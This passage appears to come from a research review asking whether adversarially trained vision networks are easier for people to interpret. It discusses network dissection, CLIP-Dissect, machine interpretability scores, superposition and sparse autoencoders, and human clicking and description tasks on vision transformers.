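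None of the human studies described here compares visualization methods on an adversarially robust network. Zimmermann and colleagues compared a robust and a standard network but used only one visualization method. Fel and colleagues varied both the method and the network, but they do not describe any of their three networks as adversarially trained. Görgün and colleagues compared methods on a single standard ResNet-50.

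The experiment would need to be fairly large. With 84 units per network and the spread of scores from Zimmermann and colleagues' pilot, the difference between MACO's two gains would have a standard error of about

$$0.15\sqrt{\frac{4}{84}}\approx 0.033$$

assuming independent averages. A difference of less than about nine points would be easy to miss. Using the same units for each method would help, because differences between units would partly cancel out.

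Testing the effect of resemblance requires different queries. Researchers could move the object in each query image onto a new background, run the edited images through the network, and keep the pairs in which the same image still activates the unit more. If participants had relied on backgrounds, photographs would lose some of their advantage over visualizations.

The processing explanation is the easiest to test, because the responses Zimmermann and colleagues collected are public. Researchers could repeat the comparison of activations on both ResNet-50s, using each unit's top photographs instead of photographs from one class. They could then check whether visualizations activate earlier layers more like photographs do in the robust network than in the standard one, and whether people predicted units best when this similarity was greatest.

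## Do units in robust networks match concepts that people can name?

Units in robust networks match nameable concepts about as often as units in standard networks, or slightly more often, but the concepts tend to be simpler. More units match colours or textures, and in most comparisons fewer match objects or their parts. Most of this evidence comes from network dissection, which needs no participants. A program compares the image regions that activate a unit with regions that people labelled in advance.

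### Scoring a unit against labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method together with Broden, a dataset that merges five collections of labelled images. It covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. One pixel can have several labels at once, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

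The program runs every Broden image through the network and collects the unit's activation maps. It finds the threshold $T$ that only 0.5% of the values exceed, counting every position in every image. It then enlarges each map to the size of its image and marks the pixels where the value reaches $T$ as active. If $M(x)$ is the set of active pixels in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the unit's score for that concept is the intersection over union:

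$$\mathrm{IoU}_c=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score for a concept is the number of pixels that are both active and labelled with that concept, divided by the number that are active, labelled or both. The program calculates this score for every concept and names the unit after the concept that scores highest. Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for that concept only if the score is above 0.04.

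Suppose a unit is active, or a dog appears, in only three images:

| Image | Active pixels | Dog pixels | Both | Either or both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog on a lawn | 400 | 900 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Fur coat | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Dog in deep shade | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 600 | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |

The score for "dog" is 300/2,000, or 0.15. Now suppose legs cover 150 pixels of the first image, 50 of them active, and 100 pixels of the third. The score for "leg" is 50/800, or about 0.06, which also passes. The unit still gets one name, "dog", and readers can't tell from that name that the unit also responds to a fur coat.

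A score of 0.04 is a low threshold, because active and labelled regions of equal size reach it by sharing only about 8% of their pixels. But a unit with a low score can still be a useful detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that scores only 0.09 for "airplane". The unit's highest activation in each image separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

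The score also depends on how common a concept is. Only 0.5% of pixels are active, so if a concept covers a larger share $s$ of the dataset, even a perfect detector can't score much more than $0.005/s$. The 11 colours together cover every pixel, so an average colour covers about 9% and can score at most about 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5% can't reach the 0.04 cut-off. Counts of colour detectors therefore depend heavily on whether researchers apply that cut-off.

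In 2017, Bau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the program's labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. The workers saw 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. Among units that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the program's labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For labels written by people, they accepted 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first. Broden's words for simple patterns often did not fit what the early units responded to. This is a problem for comparisons with robust networks, where the increase is in units labelled with simple patterns.

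### More colours and textures, fewer dogs

Chen and colleagues dissected standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They tested 1,152 units from AlexNet, 5,808 from GoogLeNet and 3,904 from ResNet-50, and named each unit after its highest-scoring concept. They don't mention the 0.04 cut-off.

| Units labelled as | Change in robust AlexNet | Change in robust GoogLeNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
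| Colours | +117% | +102% |
| Textures | +7% | +34% |
| Objects | −28% | −20% |
| Object parts | Not given | −26% |

ResNet-50 followed the same pattern. These percentages make the change look larger than it is, because colour units are rare to begin with. The standard ResNet-50 has 127, about 3% of the units tested. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all tested units in AlexNet, 15% in GoogLeNet and 10% in ResNet-50 shifted to colours and textures. These estimates are differences between totals, and no one observed the shift in particular units.

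The increases were often larger in later layers, where standard networks have most of their object detectors. The increases are unlikely to come only from chance differences between training runs, because the number of detectors hardly changed when Bau and colleagues trained a standard AlexNet several times from different random weights.

The units that matched objects also matched simpler ones. Robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog units, 13 fewer cat units and 11 fewer person units than the standard version, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Broden counts sky and ceilings as objects, so the 28% drop in object units is only part of the shift toward simpler concepts. Some of the new sky units may just respond to smooth blue areas.

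Units in robust AlexNet also matched fewer concepts, an average of 22.43 compared with 26.07 in standard AlexNet. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that robust units respond to a narrower range of images, which would be relevant to the hypothesis that units mix unrelated features. However, they counted every concept with a score of at least 0.01, and many concepts overlap. A unit that responds only to dogs can also match "head", "leg" and fur colours such as brown, while fewer concepts overlap with sky. The difference could therefore come from the shift to simpler objects, even if no unit became more selective.

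Smoother filters may explain the shift. Chen and colleagues measured total variation, which is low when neighbouring weights in a filter are similar. From the standard to the robust networks, its average fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. It rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20, although the first layer's filters became smoother. A smooth filter averages over neighbouring pixels, so random noise largely cancels out. When the researchers added noise to photographs, the first-layer activation maps of robust AlexNet stayed about as smooth as before, while those of standard AlexNet became noisier. Smooth filters probably also lose fine detail such as fur, which would make it harder to build a dog detector.

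Training on stylized photographs can also produce this result. In these photographs, an algorithm has replaced the original textures with those of a randomly chosen style. Chen and colleagues dissected a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained this way, and found more colour and texture units and fewer object and part units than in the standard network. The pattern reversed after further training on ordinary photographs. So the shift seems to occur when attacks or stylization make fine texture an unreliable guide to the label during training.

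### Why do networks that rely on shape have more texture units?

Robust networks rely more on shape than standard ones do, which seems to contradict the increase in texture units. Chen and colleagues measured this with 1,200 images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network that classifies this image as a cat has used the shape, and one that classifies it as an elephant has used the texture. On average, the three robust networks classified images by shape 67% of the time, and the standard ones 25%. These percentages exclude the images that a network classified as neither, which made up 27% to 44% of the total, depending on the network.

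The results of other tests are mostly consistent with this. When the researchers cut photographs into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the shape, the standard ResNet-50 classified 58% correctly and the robust one 34%. The robust one classified 22% of silhouettes correctly and the standard one 4%. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a robust ResNet-50 classified 20.1% of stylized images correctly and a standard one 11.4%, and *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) also found that a robust network did better on such images. However, Chen and colleagues' robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on stylized images (12.5% against 13.7%).

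The apparent contradiction comes partly from two meanings of "texture". In the cat-and-elephant test, texture means the surface of an object, while in Broden it means a kind of pattern, such as "striped" or "banded". A unit that responds to parallel lines will match "striped", but it may also respond to the two edges of a bottle, and later layers can combine such edges into a shape. Broden has no labels for single lines or silhouettes, so dissection can't give such a unit a better name. Chen and colleagues recommend adding these labels.

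They tested the role of texture units by setting one unit's output to zero at a time. They then counted the images whose label changed, separating those the network had originally classified by shape from those it had classified by texture. In standard AlexNet, zeroing a unit labelled "spiralled" changed the label of 18 images classified by shape, including clocks, and 22 classified by texture. In robust AlexNet, zeroing a unit labelled "banded" changed 17 shape answers and 19 texture answers, and the unit helped the network recognize both the shapes and the textures of knives and bottles. So a unit with a texture label can contribute to recognizing shapes.

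Chen and colleagues also claim that robust units are generalists, and this is less convincing. On average, removing a texture unit from standard AlexNet changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers, while in robust AlexNet the numbers were about equal. But the two networks had very different numbers of answers to lose. Standard AlexNet gave about 2.8 texture answers for every shape answer, and robust AlexNet gave only about 0.53. If $n$ is the number of changed answers and $N$ the number of answers that could have changed, the relative effect on texture is

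$$\frac{n_{\text{texture}}/N_{\text{texture}}}{n_{\text{shape}}/N_{\text{shape}}}\approx\begin{cases}2/2.8\approx 0.7 & \text{standard AlexNet}\\ 1/0.53\approx 1.9 & \text{robust AlexNet}\end{cases}$$

By this measure, texture units in robust AlexNet matter more for texture than for shape, but those in standard AlexNet do not. The experiment still explains how a network with many texture units can recognize shapes, but it doesn't show that robust units are more general. The researchers report these averages only for AlexNet.

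Removing one unit at a time can miss functions that several units share, because removing one changes very little when the others do nearly the same thing. This is a bigger problem for robust networks. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, counted units whose activation maps were nearly identical to another unit's in the same layer. Robust networks had more of these units, and the number tended to grow with the perturbation budget.

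Removing whole groups of units avoids this. Bau and colleagues (2020) took a standard scene classifier and removed the 20 units, out of 512 in its last convolutional layer, that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts. Its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5% (guessing gives 50%), while its accuracy across all 365 scenes hardly changed. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. This partly answers the objection in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that dissection alone doesn't show whether a unit plays the role its label suggests. Running the same experiment on a robust network would show whether its colour and texture units are equally important.

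### Other networks and other labelling methods

In an earlier study, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) found more texture units but no clear loss of object units. They trained three networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images, using a weaker, single-step attack and penalizing changes that the attack caused in the network's internal representation. They then dissected the networks using both clean and attacked Broden images. The table shows the percentage of units that matched a concept. The last two columns add up all six categories, including materials and scenes.

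| Network | Colours | Textures | Parts | Objects | Any concept | Any concept, attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, standard | 0.4 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 17.2 | 38.7 | 28.6 |
| AlexNet, robust | 0.4 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 16.4 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| VGG16, standard | 0.2 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 34.6 | 62.4 | 13.0 |
| VGG16, robust | 0.2 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 30.9 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.0 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 33.8 | 57.5 | 12.2 |
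| ResNet-18, robust | 0.2 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 33.8 | 69.8 | 26.7 |

In all three pairs, more of the robust network's units matched a concept that people can name, though for AlexNet and VGG16 the gain on clean images was only two to four percentage points. The robust networks also kept more of their matches under attack. In a standard network, an attack can stop a dog unit from responding to a dog, or make the unit respond to something else.

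The weaker attack may explain why Dong and colleagues found little loss of object units. Their colour results may have more to do with the scoring than with the attack. They must have used a cut-off, since many units matched nothing, and if it was the usual 0.04, common colours could never pass. Chen and colleagues may have counted colour units that scored below 0.04.

CLIP-Dissect, a method that avoids this limit, also finds more colour units. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with text. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) explains that the method takes a list of words and a set of images, which don't need region labels. CLIP calculates how well each word fits each image. If the images that fit "red" best also activate a unit most, the method labels that unit "red".

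In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) applied CLIP-Dissect to two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one adversarially with a multi-step attack. In the second-to-last layer, the robust network had 30 colour units and the standard one had 2. The robust network had fewer units for objects, scenes and parts. They say this pattern was consistent across several trained models. They suggest that objects more often depend on fine patterns that an attack can easily disturb, whereas colour is harder to change.

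Khan and colleagues' result is useful support for Chen and colleagues' because the two studies used different training data, types of attack and labelling methods. But it doesn't test the choice of words, since both studies took their word lists from Broden.

The networks' behaviour also suggests that the colour units matter. Carletti and colleagues replaced every pixel of an image with the image's average colour. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, robust networks classified 16% to 18% of these single-colour images correctly and a standard network 8%. On ImageNet, the effect was tiny (0.37% for a robust ResNet-50 and 0.26% for a standard one). A coloured border five pixels wide, which covers less than 9% of an ImageNet photograph and would not confuse a person, lowered the accuracy of robust networks more than twice as much as that of standard ones. However, *What Do Adversarially Robust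 Models Look At?* found that reversing the colours of images reduced the performance of a robust and a standard network about equally, so robust networks are not more sensitive to every change in colour.

Newer methods replace the fixed list with free text. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to combine several descriptions into one label, then refines the label with synthetic images. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator in repeated rounds. These methods could label a unit "long vertical edges", which Broden's list doesn't allow. If they gave such labels to many of the "banded" and "striped" units in Chen and colleagues' robust networks, the conflict between texture units and reliance on shape would largely disappear.

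More flexible labels are not always better, however. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) labelled units in a ResNet-50 using 100 random resamplings of the images. Network dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which tended to produce abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Someone who knows only that a unit detects "fostering" would have trouble picking the photograph that activates it. Free text doesn't solve the problem of units with several triggers either, because *LINE* can describe one trigger and miss the rest.

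### Are simpler units easier for people to understand?

Knowing that a unit responds to red lets a person predict its activation for many new photographs. But strawberries, fire engines and postboxes can all be red, so the unit's activation explains little about how the network tells them apart. A dog unit near the end of a network is more informative, since its activation means the network has largely recognized the dog by that point. In Khan and colleagues' standard network, the second-to-last layer had 15 units for dogs, 11 for cars and 10 for cats, while the robust network had 1, 3 and 3. To understand how the robust network recognizes a dog, a person would have to work out how it combines many simpler units. Predicting one unit at a time doesn't test whether they can do this.

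Simple units may not be easier to predict, either. The easy units in Borowski and colleagues' experiments tended to respond to clear object parts or shapes. Workers in the 2017 dissection study agreed with human-written labels more often in the last layer, where objects and parts are common, than in the first.

If simple units are easier, the effect on average scores would be small. Suppose that 10% of a ResNet-50's units shift from objects and parts to colours and textures, as Chen and colleagues estimate, and that people predict the simpler units 20 percentage points better. The network's average score would then rise by only

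$$0.10\times 20=2\ \text{points}$$

Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed this, so simple units may still be easier even though the scores with photographs were similar. The shift is also unlikely to explain much of the robust network's gain with visualizations. Scores for the two kinds of unit would have to differ by 40 to 50 points for the shift to produce a gain of four or five points. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different robust ResNet-50s and sampled their units differently.

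None of the dissections of robust networks tested whether people could predict activations, and a unit with a good label may still be hard to predict. The label describes the 0.5% of positions where the activation map is highest, while the human experiments rank images by the average of the whole map. For example, a unit may be most active on dogs' eyes while its average depends more on weak responses to grass. This could be a greater problem in robust networks, where Carletti and colleagues found more units that are active almost everywhere in every image.

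## Would other measures of interpretability favour robust networks?

Human tests cost roughly $16 per unit, which is too expensive to cover many units. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only 84 units from one robust network, which has to represent all other robust networks. A cheaper measure could cover every unit in many networks, and a different kind of measure might detect a benefit that the forced-choice task misses. But few researchers have applied such measures to robust networks, and the results so far show no clear advantage for those networks.

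### Replacing the participant with a similarity model

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice task. They replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model that other researchers had trained to predict how similar two images look to people. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers, or vector, and compares two vectors by their cosine similarity $f$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

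Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two queries. For each query $q$, the program calculates how much more it resembles the first set than the second:

$$\Delta(q)=\frac19\sum_{e\in E^+}f(q,e)-\frac19\sum_{e\in E^-}f(q,e)$$

It then converts the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

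The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of queries. The researchers fitted the only free parameter, $\alpha$, to human scores for 5% of the units. They give its value as 0.16, but with cosine similarities, multiplying by 0.16 would mean $p$ could never exceed 0.66, and their scores go up to 0.99. They probably divide by 0.16, which makes $\alpha$ about 6.25.

In the eagle and bookcase example, suppose the eagle's average similarity is 0.50 to the bird photographs and 0.30 to the indoor ones, while the bookcase's is 0.25 and 0.40. Then $\Delta$ is 0.20 for the eagle and −0.15 for the bookcase, and $p=\sigma(6.25\times 0.35)\approx 0.90$.

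The program measures only whether the photographs at each end of the unit's range look alike, and doesn't identify the feature they share. It also gives the bookcase's resemblance to the indoor photographs as much weight as the eagle's resemblance to the birds. Elimination therefore raises the score, and Colin and colleagues found that elimination helps people more with some networks than with others.

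### How well does the score predict human answers?

Across individual units, the machine and human scores had a correlation of 0.80. Human scores based on about 30 responses are noisy. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel simulated that noise and estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.82. Two older similarity models reached about 0.7 and 0.5.

The correlation of 0.98 across networks is less impressive than it looks. It covers 14 experimental conditions, because people judged two of the nine networks under several settings. All nine networks scored about 80% with the most extreme photographs, so much of the spread probably comes from the harder tasks. The similarity model that reached only about 0.5 for individual units also reached 0.98 across networks. A high correlation across networks doesn't show that the score can rank two networks that people find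 about equally difficult, such as the robust and standard ResNet-50.

The researchers also made predictions before collecting new human data. They computed machine scores for the untested units of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in one and 0.59 in the other. A new group of 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk then did the forced-choice task. They did better on the units predicted to be easy than earlier participants had on randomly chosen units, and worse on those predicted to be hard. The correlation on the new data was 0.85, although picking units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get.

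This is good evidence that the score can separate easy units from hard ones, but weaker evidence that a difference of one or two points between networks is meaningful.

### Where do robust networks rank?

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks by computer, using photographs as reference images. This took less than an hour per network on average. At $16 per unit, the same work with human participants would cost over a billion dollars.

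The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so the averages differed mainly because some networks had more units that were very hard to interpret.

The robust ResNet-50 is among the 835 networks, but the researchers don't report its score. Readers have to infer its rank from the order of the labels on the charts, which is unreliable. It appears to rank slightly below the standard ResNet-50 when the queries are the most extreme photographs, and above it when they come from the 2nd and 98th percentiles. The second result is interesting because nobody has tested people on the robust network with these less extreme photographs, which make the task harder. The size of either difference is unknown, and both could be tiny.

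The list also includes versions of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2 whose file names mark them as adversarially trained. The researchers don't discuss them or say where they rank.

More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.55. The robust ResNet-50 is less accurate than the standard one, so on that trend alone it should score higher. It doesn't appear to do so with extreme photographs, though a correlation of this size allows many exceptions.

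The researchers also followed one standard ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data. Its score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. So a standard network can get a high machine score because it is undertrained. Anyone who finds a higher score for a robust network will have to check whether low accuracy explains it.

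All these rankings use photographs, whereas the human gain for the robust ResNet-50 came from visualizations. The score can also be computed with visualizations, and for the networks that people had judged that way, its averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages, without any retuning. Running the visualization version on the robust networks that Salman and colleagues trained at different perturbation budgets would be an easy next step, but it could not show why robust visualizations help. DreamSim can use only resemblance, so robust visualizations would score higher if they simply looked more like photographs.

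*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026), a conference poster, proposes a related method. It uses similarity models in an odd-one-out task to measure how consistent a unit's most activating images are. A second version measures how varied a set of units is. This would be useful for robust networks because they can have many nearly identical units, so their units could all be very readable but show the same few things. The abstract reports no results and does not mention robust networks.

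### Superposition

The measures above all score single units, but a unit may be the wrong thing to interpret. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as fur or wheels) than it has units, and each feature is a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more features if their directions overlap slightly, which causes little interference as long as few features are present at once.

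If many features share the same units, a single unit will respond to several unrelated things, like the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. The overlap also gives an attacker something to exploit. If features $i$ and $j$ have directions $\vec f_i$ and $\vec f_j$, activating feature $i$ by an amount $a_i$ makes feature $j$ look more active by

$$a_i\,\langle\vec f_i,\vec f_j\rangle$$

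Normally, the network can filter out small amounts of this interference by subtracting a constant. But if 200 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.05, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.05, each adds only 0.0025 to "dog", but together they add 0.5.

Adversarial training might therefore push a network to reduce these overlaps, which would make it more robust and its units easier to read. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) predicts that more robust networks might be more interpretable. But reducing superposition would not make units easier to read if they mix features for another reason. For instance, a layer may have enough units for all its features, but the features' directions may not line up with the units.

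### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

The clearest support comes from toy models, small networks that compress a list of known features into a few units and then try to reconstruct it. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, but it includes only a brief trial of adversarial training.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition, using networks with 100 features and 20 units. When they made features rarer, the network represented more of them and generally became easier to attack. When they trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, the network represented fewer features. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features interfered about twice as much on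 average in the standard network as in the robust one.

Toy models whose features formed opposite pairs were an exception, and were less vulnerable than their amount of superposition suggested. Two features that point in opposite directions can share a line with little interference, because activating one makes the other negative, and the network sets negative values to zero. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) has a similar result. Adversarially trained toy models dropped more features than standard ones, the dropped features interfered more than the ones they kept, and the remaining features tended to form opposite pairs. Dropping features leaves fewer to fit into the same space. It is also consistent with the account by Tsipras and colleagues, in which a robust classifier gives up weak but useful patterns.

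Real networks are harder to study because nobody knows the full list of their features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a longer list $z$ with few active entries, then reconstructs $x$ from it. A common version minimizes

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\quad x'=W_{\text{dec}}z$$

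where ReLU sets negative values to zero and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the training discourages active entries. Each entry of $z$ has its own direction in the layer and, if the method works, corresponds to one feature.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, and say they can't think of another change that would lower the error.

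I can think of at least one. Carletti and colleagues found that robust networks have more units with nearly identical activation maps, and duplicates are easy to reconstruct however many features the network stores. Gorton and Lewis are more careful in their discussion, acknowledging that the measure is indirect and that they cannot change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness follows. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which covers toy models and vision transformers, also reaches a limited conclusion: superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

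The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also train a sparse autoencoder, but count how many features the layer effectively uses. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation across many inputs, the effective number of features $F$ and the amount of superposition $\psi$ in a layer with $N$ units are

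$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, $F$ falls to about 2.6. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

Bereska and colleagues then adversarially trained networks of different sizes on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. With two classes, the effective number of features rose by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it often fell, by up to 60%. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the later layers gained many. So a network can become more robust while its superposition increases.

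The two ResNet-18 results don't necessarily conflict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so on Bereska and colleagues' account, ImageNet should push a network of the same size towards fewer features. But they did not test ImageNet, and the two papers measure superposition differently. I think superposition is more likely to fall than rise in a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but I'm not confident that it would in every layer.

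None of these experiments involves people interpreting anything. If less superposition made robust units much easier to understand, people should have predicted their responses better from photographs, but Zimmermann and colleagues reported no such gain. Chen and colleagues matched fewer concepts to each robust unit, but that doesn't establish whether robust units are easier to understand.

### Do people understand dictionary features better?

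If units mix features, researchers can instead show people the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared single units with features from dictionary methods, a family that includes sparse autoencoders. In three online experiments using ResNet-50 and VGG16, they tested whether 481 people could recognize a common pattern in the most activating images and find it in new ones. People did better with the dictionary features than with single units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

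ResNet-50 was also easier to interpret than VGG16, but only when people saw dictionary features. The researchers attribute this to ResNet-50's features lining up less well with its units, so tests on units miss the difference. Comparisons of robust and standard networks could have the same problem. If adversarial training changed how well features line up with units, the two networks could score similarly on units even though one has more interpretable features, or they could score differently only because their alignment differs. Neither network in this study is described as adversarially trained, so the study gives no evidence about which is true.

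The machine score shows a less consistent benefit. In one GoogLeNet layer, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that sparse autoencoder features scored about the same as the original units, which were already at 0.91. In a ResNet-50 layer where the units averaged 0.85, the features scored up to 0.92. There may be less to gain where the units are already easy to interpret.

### Asking people where and what

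In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong alternative. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers. For each network, they picked the three features that mattered most to the classification of each of 559 ImageNet photographs, which gave 1,677 trials. People saw a MACO visualization of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it is active in them.

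In the first task, people clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The score depends on how the activation at that point ranks among all the pixels. Suppose it is higher than 90% of them, and the image's average activation is higher than 60%. The click then scores

$$0.5+0.5\times\frac{0.9-0.6}{1-0.6}=0.875$$

A click at a point of average activation scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance, but random clicks would not average 0.5 for every feature. If a share $p_\mu$ of the pixels have below-average activation, random clicks score $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$ on average. For a feature confined to a small area, $p_\mu$ might be 0.8, and random clicks would average 0.35. The scale therefore slightly understates how well people do on such features.

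In the second task, people described the feature in their own words. Plausibility is how well each description fitted the most active parts of the nine photographs, as measured with CLIP. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions were, as measured with a language model. The analysis includes about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table combines these results with accuracy figures from a related conference abstract on the same six networks.

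| Network | Where (median, %) | Plausibility | Agreement | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 78.2 |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 78.9 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 84.0 |
| DINOv3, trained on images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 83.9 |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 78.2 |
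| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 80.0 |

ViT-B did better on all three measures than the four newer networks of the same size. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last in the clicking task and in agreement. Confidence was also a poor guide for visualizations in the 2023 experiment.

Colin and colleagues conclude that task performance does not predict interpretability. The correlation between clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which was not significant, and neither were the results for two other visual tasks. But with six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a sizeable trade-off. The researchers also label their figures as rank correlations, but applying the ordinary formula to the scores in the table gives −0.48, while using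 ranks gives about −0.75. I consider the relationship with accuracy unresolved.

Locality, or how far a feature's activation is confined to a small part of the image, did predict the scores. Its reported correlation with the clicking score was 0.91. This is also labelled a rank correlation, but six networks without ties can't produce that value (the nearest possible ones are 0.89 and 0.94), so it is probably an ordinary correlation too. The result makes sense, since a small active area gives people something definite to look for. The scoring method can't easily explain it, because random clicks score lower on local features. But with only six networks that differ in many ways, the correlation can't show that locality causes the higher scores.

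None of the six transformers is described as adversarially trained. Carletti and colleagues found that robust networks have more units that are active almost everywhere, so it would be worth measuring locality in robust networks. But their finding is about units in convolutional networks, and it would be a mistake to predict from these six transformers that robust networks are harder to interpret.

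### Does training on human judgments help?

Training a network to judge similarity as people do might also make its features easier to understand. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used the clicking task to compare DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on human judgments. Those judgments come from a dataset called NIGHTS and concern fine-grained similarity, such as which of two images looks more like a third.

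The version trained on human judgments had a median score of 86.8%, compared with 71.2% for the original DINOv2 and 78.1% for DINOv3. It scored significantly higher than both, based on responses from 119 people. Its features were more local and looked less rich, and its ImageNet accuracy was 77%, seven percentage points below the original's.

A later abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, seems to point the other way. They compared the six transformers in the table and found no significant correlation between clicking scores and agreement with NIGHTS (−0.41). The correlation between clicking scores and agreement with coarse-grained judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, was 0.84.

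The abstract doesn't retest the workshop result, because it leaves out the version of DINOv2 trained on human judgments. That version agrees with NIGHTS 95.5% of the time, while the six networks in the abstract agree between 83.5% and 87.8% of the time. We can learn little from such a narrow range about what happens when training raises agreement well above it. Adding the omitted network would change the correlation from −0.41 to about +0.37, so we can conclude little from either number.

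The workshop experiment is better evidence about the effect of training, because it compares a network before and after it. But it covers only one such network, and the extra training may have helped by making features more local or simpler rather than more human-like. Neither paper includes an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy and makes networks less sensitive to changes that people barely notice, but nobody has used the clicking task to test whether it brings the same benefit.

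## Do people and robust networks agree in other tests?

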